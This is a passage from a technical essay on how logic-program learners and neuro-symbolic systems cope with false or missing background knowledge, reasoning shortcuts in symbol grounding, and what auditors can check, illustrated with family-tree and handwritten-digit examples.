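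Propper, an extension of Popper, was the best learner. Popper needs every fact to be true or false, so the user has to discard detections below some threshold. Suppose the detector gives a confidence of 0.45 that an object is a person, 0.9 that another is a car and 0.8 that they are close together. A threshold of 0.5 removes the person, so Popper cannot use the picture to learn a rule about people. Propper keeps all three numbers and multiplies them, which gives the rule a score of 0.324 on this picture.

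In a second test, the learners had to recognise a person next to a car in photographs of everyday scenes. They trained on eight positive and eight negative images, and the researchers repeated the test five times with different images:

| Learner | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Propper, better scoring method | 0.947 |
| Propper, other scoring method | 0.754 |
| Support vector machine | 0.668 |
| Popper, best of three thresholds | 0.596 |
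| Popper, worst of three thresholds | 0.320 |

Keeping the confidence scores clearly helped, though chance may have played a part because there were only five runs. Hillerström and Burghouts conclude that the scoring method has little effect, yet the two versions of Propper differ by 0.193, more than half the gap between the better version and Popper. In one of the five runs, Propper learned a rule that required no relation between the person and the car. That rule still had an F1 score of 0.88, so a high score did not guarantee that Propper had learned the intended concept.

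### Contradictory and irrelevant statements

Errors that cause contradictions can stop a symbolic system completely. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, because no situation satisfies all the statements. *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* (2025) tested this by corrupting 1% or 2% of the statements, at least 1,000 in each case, in three knowledge bases, which are large collections of statements about classes and relations. Symbolic reasoners failed on most of the corrupted versions, while EBR, a neural reasoner, still found most of the right members of each class.

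In another test, four symbolic learners used data about cancer-causing chemicals with 10% inconsistency. None of them produced a result with Pellet, a standard symbolic reasoner. With EBR, all four reached an F1 score of 1.00, and with two other reasoners, they scored between 0.66 and 0.99. A developer who needs an answer from unreliable data would prefer EBR. But EBR's answers come without a proof and don't reveal the contradiction, so an auditor might prefer Pellet, because its failure shows that the data need correction.

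Even true statements can interfere with learning if they are irrelevant, because they can enlarge the space of programs to search. For a program with three rules of two conditions each, halving the number of predicates makes that space 512 times smaller, according to the formula Ai and colleagues used to estimate how many programs a person can search.

*Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs* (Cropper, 2019) studied what happens when a learner adds every program it learns to its background theory. In one experiment, each task was to build a Lego structure from a single example. A learner that kept every program began to get much worse after 12,000 tasks, and with 20,000 tasks it solved about 80% of them. A version that stopped using duplicate programs solved all of them, three times faster. In a robot-planning experiment, keeping every program lowered the share of tasks solved by less than one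 percentage point, because the learner could almost always reuse a stored program and rarely needed more than two new rules.

Cropper counted a task as solved when the learner found a program, and did not test the programs on new cases. The experiments therefore measure how much a crowded theory hinders search, not how it affects accuracy. Removing duplicates also leaves false rules in place, and these become more harmful when a learner reuses them. If someone stores the father's-side rule under the name "grandparent" and uses it to define great-grandparents, the new program finds only four of the eight true pairs on the tree.

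Experts can help by deciding which predicates a learner should use first. In *An Empirical Study of the Use of Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, King and Bain, 2003), a learner added groups of biochemistry predicates in order of relevance. The learner found models about as accurate as those learned with the whole theory, in substantially less time, and did better than when it added the groups in random order. This approach depends on someone knowing which predicates are relevant, and the definition of a relevant predicate can still be false.

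### Revising the theory

The most direct remedy is theory revision, which lets a system change the background theory as well as add rules to it, but it is difficult to decide what to change. Cropper and Dumančić mention the 1995 system FORTE as an example of theory revision.

In the family with the false spouse rule and the negative example (jake,andy), the correct grandparent rule would fit if the system deleted the spouse rule, the fact that John is married to Mary, or the fact that Mary is Andy's mother. Each is a single deletion, and the examples do not favour any of them. If the system deletes the marriage fact, the false rule remains and will cause the same error with the next stepfather.

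More examples can narrow the choice of revisions, and a user can also forbid changes to statements that come from a reliable source. Revision still creates work for an auditor because the system may alter an approved theory. A mislabelled example could lead it to delete a true rule. The auditor therefore needs a record of every change and the examples that prompted it.

### Adding what is missing

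Predicate invention can restore a missing definition, such as defining "parent" from facts about fathers and mothers. Cropper and Dumančić say that invention has been shown to reduce the problem of missing background knowledge, but that ILP still depends heavily on human input.

Inventing predicates cannot restore missing observations. The ten facts about fathers divide most of the family into two unconnected groups, one containing Alice and the other containing Ted and Bob. A learner therefore cannot use those facts to define a predicate that records that Alice is Ted's mother. It could invent a predicate and list the pair (alice,bob) under it, but this would only memorise the example.

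A learner can also supply a missing rule if the theory already contains the necessary terms. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inductive Learning for Possibilistic Logic Programs Under Stable Models*, illustrate this with a pregnant patient who is vomiting and could take either of two medicines. Their theory gives her medicine B if she has not taken medicine A, but no rule ever gives her medicine A. One of the positive examples describes an outcome in which she takes A. Adding this rule makes both outcomes possible:

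```
medicine_a :- vomiting, not medicine_b.
```

The theory already described the effects of medicine A, so the learner only had to find the condition for giving it. It could not have found a third medicine that the theory never mentioned. A doctor would also have to check the new rule, because a rule can fit the examples and still be unsafe.

### Tolerating errors

Noise-tolerant learners accept a program that gets some examples wrong. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* introduces Noisy Popper, which can return a useful program where the original Popper returns none. However, it loses Popper's guarantee of finding an optimal program and runs less efficiently on data without errors.

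This tolerance can allow a system to learn a correct rule despite a false theory. With the spouse rule in the theory and (jake,andy) among the five examples, Aleph's score (positives covered minus negatives covered) is 1 for the correct grandparent rule and 2 for the father's-side rule. If the user labels every pair in the family, the correct rule scores 14 and the father's-side rule 12. Aleph would then select the correct rule, but the system would still derive that Jake is Andy's grandparent, because Aleph would have treated a true example as a mistake and left the false spouse rule in place.

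Tolerating errors in the examples can also hide a gap in the background theory. When (alice,bob) was a positive example and the theory left out mothers, a strict learner limited to one rule failed, and that failure was a useful warning. A tolerant learner could dismiss the example as an error and return the father's-father rule. The penalties in *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* have the same weakness, because they apply only to examples and the learner takes the background program as given.

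Errors from a faulty theory also tend to repeat. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes a similar problem with an agent that tracks its progress through a task from unreliable observations. If the agent stays in one place, it receives the same observation again, but the system counts each repetition as independent evidence. If one observation raises the odds of a claim from even to 4 to 1, counting it three times would raise them to 64 to 1, although the repeats add no information. In the same way, a learner that treats a hundred errors from one false rule as a hundred separate faults will misjudge how reliable its data are.

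### Weighting rules and facts

A user can give doubtful statements a lower weight instead of treating every statement as certain. In Hu and colleagues' system, a conclusion gets the lowest of the weights of the rule and conditions used to reach it. If several derivations lead to the same conclusion, it keeps the highest of their weights.

In the family example, this method would mark the doubtful conclusions. Suppose the spouse rule has a weight of 0.6 and everything else has a weight of 1. The conclusion that Jake is Harry's grandparent keeps a weight of 1 because its proof does not need the spouse rule, while the conclusion that he is Andy's grandparent has a weight of 0.6. An auditor could list every conclusion with a weight below 1 and find exactly the three that depend on the doubtful rule: that John is Andy's parent, and that Jake and Matilda are Andy's grandparents.

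In the medical example, experts supply the weights. If an expert is certain that a parent's spouse is always a parent, the false conclusions receive a weight of 1, like the true ones. Learning may not correct this, because when Hu and colleagues combine two programs that contain the same rule with different weights, they keep the higher weight. Adding learned rules can therefore strengthen a background rule but not weaken it.

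Propper takes its weights from the object detector, so no expert has to set them, but any misplaced confidence in the detections carries over. Hillerström and Burghouts attach weights only to facts and suggest probabilistic rules as a next step. Their method could represent uncertainty about whether John and Mary are married, but not about a rule that marriage makes someone a parent.

### What an auditor can see and what a network can learn

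An auditor of a logic program has an advantage when the background theory contains a false statement, because the auditor can read the statement and see it in every proof that uses it. If Jake complains that the system calls him Andy's grandfather, the proof leads from Jake to John, from John to Mary by marriage, and from Mary to Andy. The auditor can question the spouse rule, delete it and confirm that only three conclusions disappear, all of them about Andy. A neural network that had learned the same assumption from records of stepfamilies would store it across its weights. Testing could reveal it, as with the asthma patients, but only if the auditor thought to include a stepfamily.

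This advantage depends on someone recognising that the statement is false. The spouse rule is true of many families, and an auditor reading hundreds of background rules could easily accept it. Reading the theory is much less useful for finding omissions. The program that lacked mothers gave six correct answers, each with a valid proof, but nothing in the proofs showed that ten other pairs were missing. To find the gap, the auditor would need an independent list of grandparents or would have to ask why an expected proof had failed.

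A network can sometimes fill such gaps because it learns from data without someone naming every relevant concept. The satellite detector learned to recognise vehicles without a written rule for what they look like from above. But the information has to be in the data. A network given only the ten facts about fathers could infer no more about Alice and Ted than the logic program did. The graph neural network in the satellite test used the same faulty detections as the rule learners, with at most eight labelled images of each kind, and did no better than basic Popper on the full set.

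Developers can use a neural network to look for gaps in a readable theory. If a network trained on the original records found 14 of the 16 grandparent pairs while the program found 6, the difference would suggest that the theory had left something out. The network's additional answers would not show what was missing, but they would give the auditor cases to investigate. Abductive learning usually resolves such disagreements in favor of the theory, by revising the network's output to fit it and then retraining the network on the result. If the theory is false, the network learns the same mistake, so an auditor needs to see the disagreements before the system resolves them.

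## Whether the symbols refer to what their names say

A system can misread its input even when every statement in its background theory is true. Suppose a network reads two handwritten binary digits, and a correct rule reports whether they differ (their exclusive-or):

```
differ(X,Y) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), A != B.
```

The developers train the network only on the final answer, which is whether two digits are the same. If the network labels every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0, the system still gets every answer right, even though every digit is mislabeled. More training data would not help, because the swap doesn't change the answer for any pair of digits.

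The mistake shows up when someone reuses the network with another rule, such as one that checks whether both digits are 1:

```
both_one(X,Y) :- digit(X,1), digit(Y,1).
```

| True digits | Network's reading | "Differ" | "Both are 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no (right) | yes (wrong) |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes (right) | no (right) |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes (right) | no (right) |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no (right) | no (wrong) |

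If the four pairs are equally likely, the new system is right half the time. An auditor who read only the rules would find no fault in either of them. Tracing a decision would reveal the problem only if the auditor also looked at the images. For a 0 followed by a 1, the proof correctly concludes that the digits differ, but it relies on two false facts.

### What determines the number of shortcuts

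Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), define such reasoning shortcuts formally. Let g be the true symbols for an input, α(g) the symbols that the network outputs, and β(c) the answer that the rule gives for symbols c. For a network that commits to one reading of each input, α is a reasoning shortcut if

- α(g) ≠ g for at least one possible g, and
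- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

To count the shortcuts, take all the readings the network could learn that meet the second condition and subtract one for the correct reading.

The number of shortcuts depends heavily on whether the network reads the two images together or separately. If it reads them together, it could map each of the four pairs of digits to any of the four, which allows 4⁴ = 256 readings. To get the exclusive-or right, it must map equal pairs to equal pairs and different pairs to different pairs. That leaves two choices for each pair, so 16 readings work, of which one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If one network reads each image separately, it has only four options: read the digits correctly, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. The last two fail when the digits differ, so the swap is the only shortcut.

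The number of shortcuts also depends on the rule. If the developers had trained on "both are 1" instead, a network that reads the images separately would have no shortcut, because all three wrong readings give at least one wrong answer. A network that reads them together would have 26, since it could read each of the three pairs whose answer is "no" as any of those three without changing the answer. In general, if M combinations of symbols share an answer, they multiply the number of possible readings by M^M.

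Missing training examples allow more shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with sums of handwritten digits. If the training data contain only a 4 and a 5 labelled 9, and a 3 and a 2 labelled 5, the network could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Two more examples prevent this. A pair of 5s labelled 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore 4. Adding a 3 and a 5 labelled 8 forces it to read 3 correctly, and therefore 2.

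The last factor is the training objective, to which developers can add a penalty when the network's symbols do not contain enough information to redraw the image. This discourages the network from labeling every digit 0, but it does not prevent the swap, because the network can redraw a 0 from the symbol "1" as long as it always uses that symbol for zeros.

The same problem can arise in driving. If the rule is that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, a network can confuse the two and still learn to stop at the right times. Its explanation for stopping in front of a pedestrian would then be a red light that isn't there. If the same network were used in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not rule this out, because it would only cover whatever the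 network labels "pedestrian".

### How large the gap can be

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced rsbench, a set of tasks for measuring this problem. Each task comes with the correct rules, and the researchers score the system's symbols as well as its answers. DeepProbLog had the following average F1 scores over ten runs:

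| Task | Answers | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, with few combinations in training | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Finding a shared pattern in pictures of shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Choosing safe actions in simulated traffic | 0.80 | 0.49 |

In the first task, DeepProbLog used only about half of the ten digit symbols, so it had both merged and mislabelled digits. An auditor who saw only the score of 0.94 would have no reason to suspect this.

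Bortolotti and colleagues also tested the traffic systems under ambulance rules. DeepProbLog's score for answers fell from 0.80 to 0.62. The score of a system with no explicit rules, built on the pretrained image model CLIP, fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. DeepProbLog's readable rules did not make it more reliable than the CLIP system when the rules changed.

The researchers chose these tasks because they allow shortcuts, so the scores do not show how common the problem is in other tasks. In ordinary digit addition, where the training data cover all the sums and the network reads each image separately, only the correct reading of the digits gives the right answer for every sum. Pairs of equal digits are enough to show this, because each digit gives a different sum when added to itself (only 5 gives 10, for example). In a later experiment on that task, DeepProbLog scored 0.98 for answers and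 0.99 for symbols.

The benchmark includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a network. For the exclusive-or of three bits, with every combination in the training data, it finds 24 readings that give the right answers, one of which is the correct reading. The 24 are the six possible orders of the bits, each with either none or two of the bits flipped. With a single training example, the number rises to 192.

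### Learning the symbols and the rule together

The count so far assumes that people supplied the rule. Systems such as γILP learn their rules and symbols at the same time, which allows many more shortcuts. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) counts them for the task of predicting whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. With only a few different digits, there are 64 shortcuts if the system has the correct rule and about 100,000 if it has to learn the rule too.

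The number grows so quickly because a network that merges symbols leaves much of the rule untested. Suppose there are four digits, 0 to 3, and the network uses one symbol for both even digits and another for both odd ones. The rule receives only four of the 16 possible pairs of symbols. Its answer for each of the other 12 pairs can be either of two values, so 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit this one assignment of symbols to digits.

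In one experiment, the training data left out every pair in which an even digit came before an odd one. A system could get all the training answers right by reading even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. For an even digit followed by an odd one, this gives −1, which is not a possible answer. The researchers tested a model that learned both its symbols and its rule, with different amounts of help:

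| Help during training | Familiar pairs (F1) | Pairs left out of training (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Labels for all digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Labels for all digits, and training of the rule on correct digits | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Labelling every digit improved the symbols, but it didn't ensure that the model learned the correct rule. Even in the last row, the learned rule scored only 0.69 on the missing pairs when the researchers tested it on its own with the true digits.

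An ILP learner's language bias would reduce the number of possible rules but would not necessarily remove the wrong ones. Bortolotti and colleagues observed that their models tended to settle on few symbols and simple rules. A learner that looks for the shortest program could have the same tendency, since subtracting two bits is simpler than adding two digits and checking whether the result is odd.

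### Checking whether the constraints fix the meaning

Ideally, an auditor would know before training whether a system's rules and examples allow only the intended reading. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats this as a puzzle. The network sorts its inputs into categories, and the puzzle is to work out which symbol each category could stand for.

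Suppose four categories, n0 to n3, should stand for the digits 0 to 3. The training data show that n0 and n3 add up to 3, and so do n1 and n2. If each digit belongs to exactly one category, eight assignments fit, and seven of them are shortcuts. Telling the system that n0 is 0 leaves two assignments, because n3 must then be 3. Also telling it that n1 is 1 leaves only the correct assignment.

A simple check for shortcuts is to exchange two symbols and see whether the constraints still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out shortcuts requires every such exchange to violate the constraints, but that this is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three categories that should stand for 0, 1 and 2, where each number follows the previous one and 0 follows 2. Exchanging any two numbers breaks this sequence, but the system could still classify 0 as 1,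 1 as 2 and 2 as 0 without violating any constraint.

A complete check must rule out every alternative assignment. This problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is thought to be harder. Finding the smallest set of labels from a given list that would remove the shortcuts is NP-hard.

In practice, the check can be quick. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight rsbench tasks with an answer set solver, and each run took about half a second or less. They stopped counting at 10,000. Five of the results were:

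| Task | Shortcuts if categories may share a symbol | Shortcuts if each symbol has one category |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of even or odd digits | 35 | 1 |
| Equations with digits | 4 | 0 |
| Driving from dashcam images | 10,000 or more | 10,000 or more |

The two zeros depend on the assumption that the network never uses one symbol for two categories. DeepProbLog did merge digits in the 2024 experiment, so an auditor should rely on the middle column unless the developers have prevented merging. The driving figure may be too high. For that task and three others, the researchers counted shortcuts using only two to eight made-up examples, and the real training data might rule out many of those shortcuts. A count of zero would stay zero with more examples, because they can only remove shortcuts.

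Takemura and colleagues also wrote a program that removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one category at a time. On the dashcam task, it had to fix all 21 categories, which is equivalent to labelling every concept. On the simulated driving task, which also has 21 categories, it had not finished after 100 rounds. The researchers attribute this to weak constraints, but each round should fix a category that was still open, so 21 rounds should always be enough. The more likely cause is an error in the program or in how the researchers encoded the task.

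### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols in the training data. One labelled image is enough to rule out the swap in the exclusive-or system that reads each digit separately, but larger systems need many more. If a network reads a whole scene at once, it can learn the labelled combinations of symbols and still misread the others, so in the worst case people have to label every combination.

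A few labels can help, but they don't solve the problem. In the rsbench digit task, Bortolotti and colleagues gave 100 labelled examples, covering four of the ten digits, to a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts and combines them with a learned formula. It scored 0.44 for symbols, while DeepProbLog scored 0.06 without labels. On the traffic task, with about 700 labelled examples, the same kind of model scored 0.61 for symbols but only 0.60 for answers. Large pretrained models can supply the labels more cheaply, but Marconato and colleagues warn that they sometimes misidentify even basic visual concepts.

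Training on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts that each task allows on its own. A network that reads two binary digits separately has no shortcut left if it has to answer both whether the digits differ and whether both are 1. A network that reads both images together still has three, because the pairs "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" have the same answers to both questions. Developers also need labels for every additional task and have to choose the tasks carefully.

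Choosing the tasks is harder than it looks. In the example with digits 2 to 5, a network trained on both the sum and the product can exchange 4 and 5 and still get a sum of 9 and a product of 20, although Marconato and colleagues claim that this training leaves only the correct reading. Exchanging 2 and 3 also keeps both answers correct. Adding a third task, whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out both exchanges. Marconato and colleagues point out that the sum and the comparison alone would not be enough either.

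Prototypes need fewer labels than full concept labelling. The developers choose a few labelled images for each concept, and the network assigns a new image to the concept whose examples it most resembles. Marconato and colleagues report a proof by Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as labelling everything, if images of the same concept form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Handwritten digits usually form such clusters, but pedestrians may not, because they can be distant, partly hidden or in a crowd. In the experiments they review, prototypes and full concept labels both prevented all shortcuts on tasks with digits and simple shapes, but neither prevented all of them on the dashcam task.

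When developers cannot remove a shortcut, they can at least make the system uncertain about the symbols it affects. A method called bears trains several networks that give the right answers but read the symbols as differently as possible, then averages their readings. Suppose the task is to decide whether two digits differ, and the input is a 0 followed by a 1. One network might read the digits correctly and another might swap them. The average gives each reading a probability of 50%, which shows the user that the system can't tell which digit is which. The system is still certain that the digits differ, because they differ under both readings.

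This works only if the system averages complete readings. If it treated the two digits as independent, each with a 50% chance of being 1, it would give a 25% probability each to "both are 1" and "both are 0". It would then give only a 50% probability to the digits being different, even though they differ in both networks' readings. Many combined systems assume independence to save computation.

Marconato and colleagues say that five to ten networks are enough in practice, so the method multiplies the computation needed for training. It shows people which symbols to label, without needing any labels itself, but it does not correct the symbols. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because several networks can learn the same shortcut.

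Another option is to rename the network's symbols after training, by comparing its output with a few labelled images. This would completely repair the exclusive-or network, since swapping the names 0 and 1 makes every reading correct. It cannot repair a network that uses one symbol for two digits, because renaming the symbol would not separate them.

### Whether purely symbolic systems escape

Symbols do not automatically match their names even in logic programming, which Marconato and colleagues suggest is where people get the expectation that they will. A logic program's input facts come from sensors, databases or people, and any of these can attach the wrong name to something.

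The family program can have the same fault as the exclusive-or network. Suppose a clerk swapped two column headings, so that the data list every father as a mother and every mother as a father. A parent is either a father or a mother, so the program still finds the right parents, and the grandparent rule still yields the correct 16 pairs. Now add a rule for grandfathers:

```
grandfather(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
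```

All eight pairs it returns are wrong. It lists Matilda, Alice and Mary as grandfathers and leaves out Jake, Bill and John. Both rules are correct, and an auditor who checked only the grandparent pairs would have found no errors.

In his 1976 essay *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Drew McDermott criticised programmers' trust in names. A researcher who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND assumes what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott recommended calling it something like G0034 and then trying to convince people that it captures some part of understanding.

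Consistently renaming the symbols in a logic program changes only the names in its answers. Muggleton and colleagues relied on this when they replaced "father" with q1 to test their readers. The program's correct answers are therefore no evidence that q1 means "father" rather than "mother". To establish that, someone has to compare the facts with the people they describe.

A network that learns from final answers adjusts its symbols until the answers come out right, so training can produce a shortcut. An ordinary ILP learner, by contrast, takes its background facts as given and only looks for rules. It can inherit a clerk's mistake in those facts, but it can't change the facts to fit the examples.

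Supporters of symbolic systems can also reply that an auditor can test a hand-defined predicate separately. Someone who knows nothing about footballs or the learned rule can measure how much of a region is white and check whether the robot football program's "partly white" gives the right result. Because the definition is short, the auditor can also state exactly when it holds. An auditor can test a neural predicate separately too, and a few labelled images would expose the swapped digits, but for photographs such tests give only an error rate.

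Facts in a database need the same kind of sampling. An auditor would notice the swapped columns after comparing the first birth certificate with the data. Scattered errors take longer to find. If 5% of the records are wrong, the auditor needs to check 59 randomly chosen records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. If 1% are wrong, the auditor needs to check 299.

Invented predicates are the hardest to test separately, because the learned program is their only definition and people name them afterwards. An auditor who tested Logical Vision's "convex" only on the original images of the moon and microscopic organisms would probably accept the name, but a single picture of a crater would show that it is wrong.
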